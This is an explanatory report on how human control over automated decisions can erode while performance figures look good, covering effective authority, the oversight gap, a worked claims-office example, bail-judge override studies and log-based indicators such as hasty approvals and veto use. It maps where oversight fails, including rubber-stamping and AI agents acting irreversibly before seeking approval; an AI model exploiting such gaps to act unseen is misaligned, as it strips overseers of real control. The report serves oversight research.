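# Measuring the loss of human control in organizations whose performance figures stay good

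## What it means for people to control a decision, and how control can decline unseen

Human oversight of automation means that people supervise the decisions of a machine or program and can correct or stop them. Pilots supervise autopilots, radiologists check software that marks suspect regions on a scan, hiring managers review a program's scores for applicants, and programmers approve code that an AI agent wrote. Organizations adopt these systems for speed, cost or accuracy, and keep a person involved to handle the cases the system gets wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines the overseer's job as monitoring the system and intervening when professional judgment, agreed criteria or the law calls for action to reduce a risk.

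Legislators rely on this arrangement. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the human-oversight rule in the European Union's AI Act, lists what overseers of a high-risk system must be able to do, including overriding or reversing its output and stopping it safely. The rule will apply to the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III from December 2, 2027, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

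An organization that runs such a system normally tracks output, cost and error rate. These figures measure what the people and the system produce together, so all of them can improve while the people contribute less. The error rate is also a lagging indicator, meaning that it changes only after results get worse. Finding leading indicators of a loss of control, which would change before results get worse, requires some agreement on what control is.

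### The right to decide and the ability to decide

Formal authority is the right on paper to make or refuse a decision, while effective authority is the practical ability to change it. Aghion and Tirole (1997) made this distinction for human hierarchies in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, where they called effective authority "real authority".

In their model, a manager can always overrule a subordinate who proposes projects to her. She has a probability E of learning what each project is worth, and raising E takes time and effort. When she is informed, she picks her own favorite. When she is not, she approves whatever the subordinate proposes, which is rational because a blind pick of her own would probably be worse. Her right to overrule never changes, but she controls only the fraction E of the decisions. If she has too many activities to supervise, E falls, and she approves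 many projects that an informed manager would have refused.

The model also shows why she might stop informing herself. Her expected gain is E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B, less the cost of learning. E is the chance that she is informed, e is the chance that the subordinate is informed, B is the profit from her favorite project, and α is the share of B that she can expect from the subordinate's favorite. As e and α approach 1, she can expect nearly as much from the subordinate's choice as from her own, so her reason to learn disappears. Aghion and Tirole had people in mind, but if the subordinate is a software system, the model predicts that its supervisor will know less as the system gets better, even if no one is lazy or foolish. This becomes a problem if e or α drops and she does not notice.

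The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), treats a decision as solely automated unless a person can influence it before it takes effect and has the "authority, discretion and competence" to alter it. This test appears in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on hiring tools that, according to the law firm A&O Shearman, came out on March 31, 2026 and drew on work with over 30 employers. Most of the employers thought their tools only supported human decisions, but the evidence the ICO saw indicated otherwise. In the ICO's case study, a tool marks applicants red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone but concentrates on the greens and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as automated, even though the manager clicks the button and has the same formal authority over every applicant.

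*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes being "in the loop", as a necessary step in each decision, from overseeing. A person who must approve every decision but clicks "approve" without judging is in the loop but is not overseeing. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call it "fictional human oversight" when the reviewer lacks the practical capacity for independent judgment.

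### What effective authority needs

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), approval is largely a formality unless the reviewer has usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, the authority to intervene and some way to change the result. This report adds skill and interprets authority as real permission to refuse, so the reviewer needs five things: information, time, skill, permission to refuse, and a way to make the refusal take effect. An insurance claims examiner who approves or rejects a program's recommendations can lack any of these while her job title stays the same.

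Information means both the recommendation and the evidence behind it. What the examiner sees also depends on which stage of the process she reviews. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves an AI agent's high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a single step. Agenda control is the related power to choose which options reach the person who decides. If the program shows the examiner one proposed payout and discards the alternatives, it has made much of the decision before she opens the file.

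People need enough time to control a decision, and that time is easily lost. An examiner with 500 files in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each, even if the manual requires careful review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures of systems with many AI agents.

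Skill is the ability to recognize a bad recommendation. Comprehension is narrower and harder to fake. It is the ability of the responsible people to explain and predict, without the system's help, what they approved. They must do this without help because a program can produce a fluent explanation on request, and an examiner can repeat it without understanding it. A veteran examiner who knows insurance law thoroughly may still not know why the program halved a particular payout, or what it will do with the next similar claim.

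Whether people are free to refuse depends partly on pay and promotion. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that an overseer has authority when overriding carries "no career cost under a throughput metric". Suppose the claims office ranks examiners by files closed. No rule forbids an override, but each one takes twenty minutes of paperwork and lowers the examiner's rank.

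Finally, the refusal has to change something. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) call choices that only seem to make a difference "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. If an AI agent asks for approval after doing something irreversible, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls the exchange notification rather than control. A veto stops a proposed action altogether, unlike an edit or a correction. An examiner who can change a payout from $900 to $700 but cannot hold the payment can correct the payout but not veto it.

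Sterz and colleagues draw on philosophy to reach a similar list. They argue that an effective overseer has causal power over the system or its effects, knows enough about the situation, has self-control (including the ability to stay attentive during dull work), and has fitting intentions. The examiner's five needs don't include fitting intentions. She may have the evidence, time, training and a working veto, but leave her effective authority unused because she doesn't care.

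### The oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines three terms for AI companies that automate their own research, but the terms also apply to other work. Oversight demand is how much oversight a process needs. Oversight achieved is how much people actually exercise, by understanding the process and exerting informed control over it. The oversight gap is the difference between the two.

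Oversight capacity, the ability to oversee, is a separate quantity that includes expertise and resources such as staff hours and monitoring tools. Chan and colleagues stress that capacity does not guarantee oversight, since an organization may forgo oversight to save money or out of neglect. A company can keep a full team of qualified reviewers and still have a wide oversight gap.

Automation affects all these quantities at once, and in both directions. A system that makes fewer errors than people do lowers demand, and one that takes over routine work frees hours for checking, but a faster system also produces more to check. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency where applications triple while better screening halves the error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half and the public is worse off. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking such changes. They concentrate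 on changes in demand and leave aside its absolute level because people disagree about how much delay to accept for more safety.

### A claims office with 10,000 decisions a month

Let p be the share of the program's recommendations that are wrong. Let h be the catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that examiners change or reject, and f the false override rate, the share of correct recommendations that they change or reject. The override rate, the share of all recommendations that they change or reject, is then

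p·h + (1 − p)·f

and the share of final decisions that are wrong is

p·(1 − h) + (1 − p)·f

assuming that an override of a wrong recommendation puts it right and an override of a correct one spoils it. Researchers who study advice have names for the two kinds of failure. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how they measure it, accepting wrong advice is over-reliance and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance.

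At the start, the program is wrong one time in ten and the examiners are alert. Later the program improves and the examiners stop checking its decisions. Then conditions change, for example because a storm brings in unfamiliar types of claims, and the program is again wrong one time in ten.

| | At the start | Later | After conditions change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations (p) | 10% | 2% | 10% |
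| Catch rate (h) | 80% | 5% | 5% |
| False override rate (f) | 2% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Wrong recommendations caught | 800 of 1,000 | 10 of 200 | 50 of 1,000 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 180 | 49 | 45 |
| All overrides | 980 | 59 | 95 |
| Final errors | 380 | 239 | 995 |

The dashboard improves between the start and the later month. Errors fall by more than a third, and overrides, which take staff time, almost disappear. After the storm, the later staff let through 995 errors. The original staff would have let through 380, and an office with no examiners would have made 1,000.

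A manager would have to notice something wrong in the middle column. If the examiners had stayed as alert as before while the program improved, they would have caught 160 wrong recommendations, missed 40 and wrongly overturned 196 correct ones, for 236 final errors. The inattentive staff made 239. A difference of three errors in 10,000 decisions is far below the ordinary monthly variation, so a manager could not have told the two offices apart even with a perfect count of errors.

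An office without examiners would have done slightly better than either in that month, with 200 errors. Review reduces errors only when p is greater than f/(h + f), which is about 2.4% for the alert staff and about 9% for the inattentive ones. So on the count of errors alone the alert examiners were by then doing a little harm, and someone who wanted to cut them would have had a case. What they provided was insurance: 36 extra errors in a good month, against 620 fewer in a bad one. (A count also treats all errors alike, which few claimants would accept.)

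Alert staff also look worse on time, because careful checking takes longer. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) derives the same first term for errors that escape, the draft's error rate times the chance that checking misses the error, and links that chance to the time spent checking. If finding a defect takes κ minutes on average, a check of V minutes finds it with probability 1 − e^(−V/κ). With κ at five minutes, Lijo's illustrative value, catching 80% of errors takes about eight minutes a file, and catching 5% takes about 15 seconds. For the whole office, that is roughly 1,340 hours a month compared with 43.

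Some of that saving is sound, because in Lijo's model a worker should check less as the system improves and stop checking once the error rate falls below a threshold, which depends on how long a missed error takes to undo. If it takes ten hours, the threshold is about 0.85%, and the best check at a 2% error rate lasts a little over four minutes. The examiners cut their checks from eight minutes to 15 seconds, much more than the improvement in the program justified. The model's figures are only illustrative, since Lijo tried it only on AI reviewers.

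The office's starting catch rate of 80% is an assumption, and probably a generous one. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of payment checks in the US food-aid program, also puts human success at 80%, with 60% and 100% as alternatives, but its reviewers correct real errors that an AI system has already flagged, while the claims examiners get no flag. The figure of 239 counts every error, a total no real office sees. Managers who judge the program by the mistakes its examiners catch will see these fall from 800 to 10 and conclude that it has become eighty times better, when it has become five times better.

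The oversight gap summarizes the same history. As a crude measure, it is the number of wrong recommendations that need catching minus the number that examiners catch. The gap is 200 at the start, falls to 190 just before the storm, and rises to 950 after it. The examiners' capacity is unknown. They may still be able to catch 80% of wrong recommendations if someone tells them to look, or they may have lost the skill.

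### Why the examiners may not notice either

Automation complacency is monitoring an automated system less well because it has been reliable, as when an examiner stops opening the files. Automation bias is following an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself, as when an examiner opens the file but reads only the recommendation. Sterz and colleagues quote a definition in which the recommendation is used as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Both lower h, and the extent to which reliable systems produce them is a question for experiments.

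People's sense of their own vigilance is a poor guide to whether they are catching errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent delivered correct code, code with a silent defect that passed the available checks, or code that visibly failed those checks. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and some misread evidence of it. Dissanayake and colleagues therefore distinguish perceived oversight (how attentive people feel) and behavioral oversight (what they visibly do) from effective oversight. A claims office that surveys its examiners or logs their clicks measures only perceived or behavioral oversight.

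In 12 interviews before the experiment, some people said they had cut back on checking on purpose, as they should under Lijo's model, because more checking seemed a waste once the system was doing well. Others recognized a lapse only when an output went plainly wrong, and one said that a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". In the experiment, too, participants readily spotted faulty work when the failure was visible. This matters for the figure of 995, which was calculated with the catch rate held at 5% after the storm. If the new errors are glaring, examiners may become more alert within days, and the bad month may be the only one. But if the errors look like ordinary claims, nothing will prompt examiners to check more carefully. The study shows that people can miss their own lapses, but it covered only single sessions, so it leaves open how such lapses grow over months.

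The office's dashboard does not show h, because in ordinary work nobody knows which of the accepted recommendations were wrong. The override rate is a poor substitute, since examiners who rejected 9.8% of recommendations at random would have produced the same 980 overrides as the alert staff, but 1,784 errors instead of 380. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate is not in itself a sign of good oversight, and calls for qualitative review of cases alongside it. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest using planted errors, known wrong items placed secretly among real ones, to see whether reviewers catch them.

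There are four views on what the office should have measured. The first is that it was right to measure results, since what matters to claimants is the decision and not the examiner's state of mind, and that it only needed to count errors better. The second is that it should have kept records of overrides and vetoes, and treated the fall from 980 to 59 as a warning. The third is that it should have tested the examiners themselves, by planting errors and by asking them about what they had approved. The fourth is that it should have checked who decided which options reached the examiners' screens, and whether anyone could still have switched the program off. Writers on gradual disempowerment (the slow passing of influence from people to AI systems) share this concern with the structure of the institution.

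## The view that good results are the right test of oversight

On the results view, an organization should judge its oversight by the quality of the final decisions. If the system makes fewer mistakes each year, a falling override rate is a sign of success, because equally careful examiners have fewer errors to correct. A manager who took that fall as a warning would wrongly conclude that the staff had become worse, when the program had improved.

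Measures of AI use are ambiguous in the same way. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, an online post, argues that people who use AI to write all of their code have not necessarily lost power, since the AI may be doing valuable work for them. The post still counts "rubber-stamping" as a sign of disempowerment. People who hold the results view go further and say that approving recommendations unread can be the right policy if the recommendations are good enough.

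### How much checking is enough

Moray and Inagaki, who studied how people monitor automated systems, made the classic argument for this position in 2000. An operator with several instruments cannot watch them all at once, and each glance at one that rarely fails takes attention from the others. Each instrument therefore has an optimal amount of monitoring, which depends on how often it fails and how much harm a missed failure does. Operators are complacent only if they monitor less than that. They can miss a failure without being complacent, because even the best schedule leaves gaps between glances. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on the use of the term in accident investigations, quotes Moray and Inagaki's warning that so-called complacent behavior "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

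So an investigator has to work out the optimal monitoring strategy before calling anyone complacent. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates one for a flight simulation in which participants handled several tasks, one of them automated. Participants with constantly reliable automation monitored inefficiently by the model's standard, but they became more efficient over time, which is hard to reconcile with growing complacency. But the model's optimal strategy was the same no matter how reliable the automation was, so it doesn't justify checking a system less as it improves.

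In office work the reason, as in Lijo's model, is the cost of checking. Let p be the share of recommendations that are wrong and h the catch rate, as before. Let L be the loss when an error gets through, and c the cost of reviewing one case. Without review, a case costs p·L on average. With review, it costs p·(1 − h)·L for the errors that reviewers miss, plus c. Review is the cheaper policy when

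p·h·L > c

If L is $5,000 and h is 80%, reviewing a case is worth $80 when the program is wrong in 2% of cases and $8 when it is wrong in 0.2%. A review that costs $20 therefore gains $60 at the higher error rate, loses $12 at the lower one, and breaks even at 0.5%. At 0.2%, an office that reviewed all of its 10,000 cases would spend $200,000 to prevent $80,000 of losses.

The rule applies case by case, so following it seldom means dropping review altogether. At the same 0.2% error rate, it is worth spending up to $160 to check a claim on which a mistake would cost $100,000. An office that followed the rule would process most small claims without review and have its examiners check the large or unusual ones.

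The simple rule leaves out the correct recommendations that reviewers spoil. With a false override rate of f, and the same loss L for each spoiled case, review pays only when

p·h·L > c + (1 − p)·f·L

For the claims office's alert examiners, with p and f both at 2%, the harm from false overrides (the second term on the right) is $98, more than the $80 benefit. If the false override rate is 0.5% instead, the harm falls to about $25, and a $20 review is worth its cost again. The case for the results view therefore depends heavily on how often real reviewers are wrong when they disagree with a system.

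### Overrides that made decisions worse

Some of the best evidence comes from bail judges, who decide whether a defendant goes free before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judges saw two risk scores, one for missing a court date and one for a new arrest, and a recommendation to release or detain. They could override the recommendation for any reason and did so in 18% of cases, rejecting 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

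A judge may override an algorithm only because she is more lenient than its designers, so overrides alone don't measure her skill. Angelova and colleagues therefore held the release rate fixed. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they compared misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) among those defendants with the misconduct expected among the 85% with the lowest risk scores.

It was harder to estimate what detained defendants would have done if free, because nobody can observe it. The court assigned judges to cases almost at random within a shift, so they saw similar defendants, but they released different shares of them. Some released nearly everyone below a given risk score, so the misconduct rate among those they released was close to what it would have been for the whole group. Angelova and colleagues extended the trend across judges to a release rate of 100%, then did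 the same for other score cutoffs.

Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release at the same rates as the judges. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and an estimated 69% did worse than random release, although the second estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 14 points. Among the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released. This implies that the judges tended to detain the safer defendants.

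The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. A study of results distinguished them from their colleagues, but a court that counted overrides could not have, because both groups overrode the algorithm at about the same rate. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and the weaker ones to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted after hearing about a defendant arrested for a serious violent felony while on release. They became harsher toward unrelated defendants, and their release rate fell by as much as 12 points, according to a chart in the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

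Override rates can also change for reasons unrelated to quality. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote and returned to normal soon after, while misconduct rates hardly changed.

These findings concern a points scale, which is an older kind of system. The judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, and most hearings lasted under five minutes. They had full permission to refuse but little time, so the study is weaker evidence about reviewers who have both permission and time. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, also notes that the study covered few judges and treats the success of the best ones as suggestive.

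### Combinations of people and AI

The pattern extends well beyond courts. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, and in more than 95% of the combined systems a person made the final decision. The combinations beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) but fell 0.23 short of whichever was better, people alone or AI alone.

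The effect of combining people with AI depended largely on which was better at the task alone. Where people were better, the combination outperformed both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same interface for different tasks, with the AI 73% accurate on each. On fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the combination 69%, so for every 100 answers, people introduced four more errors than they corrected. On pictures of birds, people alone scored 81% and the combination 90%, so people corrected 17 more errors per 100 answers than they introduced. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

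The newest evidence suggests that generative AI has not removed the penalty for combining people with AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the penalty disappears when only the studies from 2022 and 2023 are counted, so it might have been a feature of early systems. But *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating successor to the 2024 meta-analysis, finds that while combinations beat people alone by 0.53 across 1,955 results, they did worse than the better of the two by 0.35 in the 171 results that also tested the AI alone. The uncertainty ranges of the old and new estimates overlap, so the penalty may not have grown. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that on checkable decisions where AI is already stronger, people have repeatedly made results worse unless someone designed the collaboration deliberately. As systems improve, more decisions will fall into that category.

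Some ways of combining people and AI do improve results. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of some 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than either kind alone because they made different errors. But most organizations that keep a person in the loop have that person approve a machine's answer rather than pool several opinions. For them, the evidence supports at least part of the view that good results are the right test, since reviewers may do harm by intervening often and do better by intervening less.

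### What the view assumes

The conclusion that results are the right test follows from this only if errors eventually come to light, conditions stay the same, people agree on the goal, and the ability to intervene has no value beyond today's cases.

Many errors never come to light. A claimant whom the office wrongly turns down may not appeal, and a defendant whom a judge needlessly detains cannot show that he would have come to court. In the bail study, when Angelova and colleagues used simple best-case and worst-case guesses about the detained defendants instead of the random assignment, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%, so a court with ordinary records would have learned almost nothing from its results.

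People who hold this view reply that an organization can look for the errors directly. *When the Monitoring AI Is Usually Right, Your Team Stops Watching*, a trade article from RTInsights, recommends regularly sampling the cases that the system cleared and having a person check them against the source data as though the system had given no opinion. If auditors catch 80% of errors, a sample of 500 files would turn up about eight if the program is wrong 2% of the time and about one if it is wrong 0.2% of the time. Even at $40 a file, twice the usual price of a review, the audit costs $20,000, a tenth of the bill for reviewing everything. This is a strong reply as long as the auditors can recognize a wrong decision unaided. If they have lost that skill, the audit will find few errors even when the program makes many.

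The review rule also uses the past error rate to decide how many cases to check now. At an error rate of 0.2%, reviewing all 10,000 cases wastes $120,000 a month. If the rate jumps to 10%, as it did in the claims office after the storm, the same reviews save $3.8 million. Full review is therefore worth keeping if more than about one month in 33 is that bad and nobody can predict which ones. The bail study does not show whether judges provide this protection, because its data stop in March 2020, when the pandemic led the city to suspend the algorithm.

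That calculation may overstate how many errors the reviewers would catch, since it assumes they still catch 80% in the bad month. People who favor judging oversight by results can cite evidence that they might not. *Confirmation bias* describes a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues, who gave human-AI teams three difficult tasks with examples unlike those the AI had learned from. The teams did no better than the AI alone. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to step in on the least accurate recommendations. A monthly audit would immediately reveal a jump from 0.2% to 10%, and the office could bring its reviewers back, but it would still have to absorb the first month's errors. That is tolerable for small insurance payments but much less so where one mistake can destroy a plant, and some industrial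 accidents have followed long runs of good results.

The assumption that everyone agrees on the goal is easiest to defend in the bail study, because the law there allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues checked whether the weaker judges were pursuing some other worthwhile goal. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The more accurate judges also tended to be fairer between white and non-white defendants. But Angelova and colleagues point out that sentencing and college admissions have several legitimate aims, which makes it much harder to measure which decisions are better. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) studied college advising, where predicting outcomes accurately is only part of the job, and found suggestive evidence that students did better because advisors used their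 own judgment alongside an algorithm.

The goal can also change without the reviewers' consent. *Risk Assessment as Policy* examines a risk tool that US immigration officers used to decide whom to detain. In June 2017 the tool stopped recommending release. Officers became only slightly more likely to override its recommendations to detain, although these had become much more common, and supervisors overruled more of the officers' decisions to release. If the agency had scored itself on agreement with the tool, its figures would have looked fine. Someone who holds the results view would reply that the agency should choose L honestly, with a stated penalty for needless detention as well as for mistaken release, and that letting every officer apply private values would be worse. This reply is convincing where people can settle the penalties publicly in advance, but it helps less where the reviewer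 discovers what matters during the case, as an advisor does when talking to a student.

Finally, the rule counts only the error a review catches that day, although reviewing may also keep people able to catch later ones. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyzes the studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis and finds that most left out features that help people learn, such as telling them afterwards whether they had been right. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better in the studies that gave this feedback, though the evidence is tentative. Explanations from the AI were associated with gains when people also got feedback and with losses when they did not. If practice with feedback raises h, a review has a future value, k, and the rule becomes p·h·L + k > c. In the example with a 0.2% error rate, full review makes sense if k is more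 than $12.

People who hold this view can accept k and still doubt that routine review is a good way to earn it. An examiner whose program is wrong once in 500 files gets very little practice at spotting mistakes, and usually no feedback. A few hours a month on old claims with known answers, including many with errors, would probably teach her more for less money. But the office couldn't tell from a good month's results whether the training had worked, so it would have to test the examiners.

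## The view that records of overrides and vetoes give early warning

Testing examiners takes staff time, but most offices already have evidence about them that nobody has looked at, because the software logs and time-stamps each approval, change and refusal. People who favor using these records argue that examiners' behavior changes well before wrong decisions come to light, so a manager who reads the log can act sooner than one who waits for errors.

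The claims office example supports this view. In the good month, a manager could not have told inattentive staff from alert staff by their errors, but could have by their overrides. Alert examiners would have overridden 356 recommendations that month, while the inattentive staff overrode 59. Chance alone moves a count of 356 by about 19 in a typical month, so the shortfall is unmistakable, and it would have been visible within a week. Of the fall from 980 overrides to 59, the better program accounts for 624 and the examiners' inattention for the other 297.

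But the manager has to know the figure of 356, which depends on how often the program errs and how well alert people check it. Suppose instead that the program erred once in 200 claims, and that examiners caught 80% of its errors and wrongly overrode one correct recommendation in 500. They would also produce about 60 overrides, and the office would be working very well. So a fall in logged overrides is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't by itself show that checking has got worse.

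Benjamin Boudreaux is a policy researcher who studies how AI could erode people's control over collective decisions. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), he suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time and space they have to decide, and whether an AI system's authority covers one task or many. He thinks the trend in these measures matters more than their level. Each decision to delegate may make sense, he argues, but thousands or millions of them can leave no person really deciding anything.

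### Six indicators from ordinary logs

| Indicator | Numerator | Denominator | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate, split by stakes and by system confidence | Recommendations in the group that people change or reject | All recommendations in the group | Falls when the system improves and also when people stop checking |
| Veto use | Proposed actions that people stop altogether | Proposed actions that someone could have stopped | Nobody knows how many deserved a veto |
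| Hasty approvals | Approvals that took less than the minimum reading time | All approvals by a person | An open file may have no reader |
| Unseen decisions | Decisions that take effect without anyone opening the case | All decisions | Counts a $50 refund the same as a $100,000 claim |
| Overrides that proved right | Overrides that later evidence supports | Overrides with a known outcome | Leaves out the errors that nobody overrode |
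| Unapproved actions | Kinds of action the system may take without approval | All kinds of action it can take | Practice can differ from the written permissions |

The override rate is split by stakes because an overall rate can hide the cases that matter most. If examiners follow the review rule from the results view, they stop checking small claims as the program improves but keep checking large ones, so overrides should fall much further among small claims. If overrides fall sharply in both groups, the examiners are probably not following the rule.

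Override rates can also be compared across confidence scores. Many programs score how likely each recommendation is to be right, and attentive examiners should override the doubtful ones more often. If they override recommendations at the same rate whatever the score, either the scores are worthless or the examiners are paying attention to neither the scores nor the files. But override rates are noisy in small groups. With 100 high-stakes claims a month and a usual override rate of 2%, there is a 13% chance of a month without any overrides. The chance of three such months in a row is about 0.2%, so the office would need to wait a quarter to be confident that the lack of overrides wasn't chance.

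Banks have also long classified overrides by direction and reason. The FDIC's *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2007), part of the US deposit insurer's manual for bank examiners, defines a low-side override as approving an applicant who fails the system's criteria and a high-side override as declining one who passes. It classes an override as informational if management learns something that the scoring process leaves out, policy-based if a special rule covers that type of application, and intuitional if it rests on judgment alone. *Model Management Best Practices*, from the credit-scoring company FICO, recommends a reason code for every override and advises against vague codes such as "miscellaneous".

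Informational overrides are probably the most useful for judging control, because they show a person adding something the system cannot. If they disappear while applicants keep sending letters that the system does not use, the staff have probably stopped reading the letters.

Any override rate should be reported with the share of decisions that no person saw, because the rate can rise while people change fewer decisions. Some banks, for example, automatically approve or decline loan applications within certain score ranges and send only the rest to staff. Suppose that a bank refers 4,000 of its 10,000 applications to staff, who override 400. It then widens the automatic ranges and refers only the 1,000 hardest applications, of which staff override 200. The override rate among reviewed cases has doubled from 10% to 20%, but people now change 2% of all decisions, down from 4%, and the unseen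 share has risen from 60% to 90%. Weighting the unseen share by money or possible harm would show whether the bank had automated only the trivial cases. A single click that approves a batch of 200 files should count as 200 unseen decisions unless someone opened them.

An office can detect hasty approvals by comparing the time spent on each file with a minimum reading time, the shortest time in which a competent person could read what the decision requires. A 1,500-word claims file takes a fast reader about five minutes, so an examiner who approved it after 20 seconds did not read it. This indicator would probably have exposed the managers in the ICO's hiring case study if their employer had compared reading times for red and green applicants. It can only prove that someone read too little, since an examiner who opens a file and leaves the desk also passes the test. An experienced examiner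 may need only two fields of a simple claim, so the office has to set a separate minimum for each kind of case.

The share of overrides that proved right can distinguish good judgment from bad where a plain count cannot, as with the bail judges. But it is an unreliable warning of inattention. In the claims office, the share fell from 82% at the start to 17% in the later month, but it would have fallen to 45% that month even with alert examiners, because a better program leaves fewer errors to find. After the storm, the inattentive staff missed 950 of 1,000 errors, yet 53% of their overrides were right, which looks like a recovery.

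Often nobody learns whether an override was right. A bank that declines an applicant never finds out whether she would have repaid. When a lender has many high-side overrides, in which staff decline applicants whose scores pass the cutoff, FICO suggests approving a small portion of these applicants anyway and seeing how they pay. Some of these loans will go bad, and a similar test would be indefensible where a mistake could injure someone.

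Of the six indicators, the list of actions the system can take without approval should change earliest, because someone has to grant a permission before the system can use it. A claims program might first be allowed to pay claims under $500, then claims under $5,000, and then to deny claims. Counting permissions would give denying a claim the same weight as sending a reminder letter, so the office should list permissions by name, with the date of each change and who agreed to it.

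### What to record about vetoes

Suppose the claims examiners stop 40 payments in a month. That could be a good or bad result, depending on how many payments deserved a veto. To estimate that number, the office could ask independent reviewers to judge all 40 vetoes and a random sample of 500 of the 10,000 payments that went through. If the reviewers agree with 30 of the vetoes and find two bad payments in the sample, then about 40 bad payments went through that month. The examiners therefore stopped 30 of roughly 70 bad payments, or 43%.

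That estimate is rough because the sample contained only two bad payments. The true number that got through could plausibly be from 5 to 140, which puts the examiners' share between 18% and 86%. A larger sample would narrow the range, as would sampling more heavily from the kinds of payment that most often go wrong.

The office should also record who could have refused each proposal, meaning everyone who had the right to refuse it, saw it before it took effect and had a working way to stop it. An office with 20 examiners may find that only two have permission in the software to hold a payment and that neither works on weekends. If vetoes are rare for that reason, retraining the other 18 won't help.

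It also matters who refused. If one examiner accounts for 35 of the 40 vetoes, the office will lose most of its practical ability to refuse when she leaves. If nobody hired in the past three years has stopped a payment, the newer staff may not know how to recognize a bad one, or may not feel free to stop it.

A refusal also takes time to stop an action, and it is effective only if the action stops before it becomes irreversible. A hold that takes two days to process is useless if payments leave the same evening. The office should report the share of vetoes that took effect in time. If there have been no vetoes, it can submit a harmless test payment, refuse it and measure the time from the refusal until the payment stops.

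Finally, the log should show whether managers reversed the veto, and why. Some reversals are justified, because examiners sometimes refuse sound payments. But if 30 of the 40 vetoes were right and managers reversed 36, they must have overturned at least 26 correct refusals. The examiners could then do little more than delay payments, and they would probably soon stop vetoing them.

A veto can also work without anyone using it. If the people who configure the claims program know that the fraud team refuses any untested rule, they will stop proposing them, and the team's veto count will fall to zero. A fraud team that had given up objecting would have the same count. To tell the two cases apart, an organization needs to record the proposals that people withdrew or changed after someone objected.

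The best-known figures on how often workers use a power to stop production come from Toyota's factories. Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (2026) repeats figures that the BBC reported in the late 2000s. Workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord that signals a problem about 2,000 times a week, compared with about twice a week at a new Ford truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan. Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2* attributes the difference to trust, saying that Toyota's workers expected support from their leaders while Ford's workers feared theirs.

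This is plausible, but the numbers alone cannot establish it, because they don't include how many problems arose in each plant or how many vehicles each one built. The Toyota figure is also uncertain. *Lean Manufacturing*, an article by the training company Gemba Academy, gives a figure of 5,000 pulls a day for an output of 2,000 vehicles, taken from Toyota's virtual tour of its Kentucky operation. Over a five-day week, that is more than twelve times the BBC's number.

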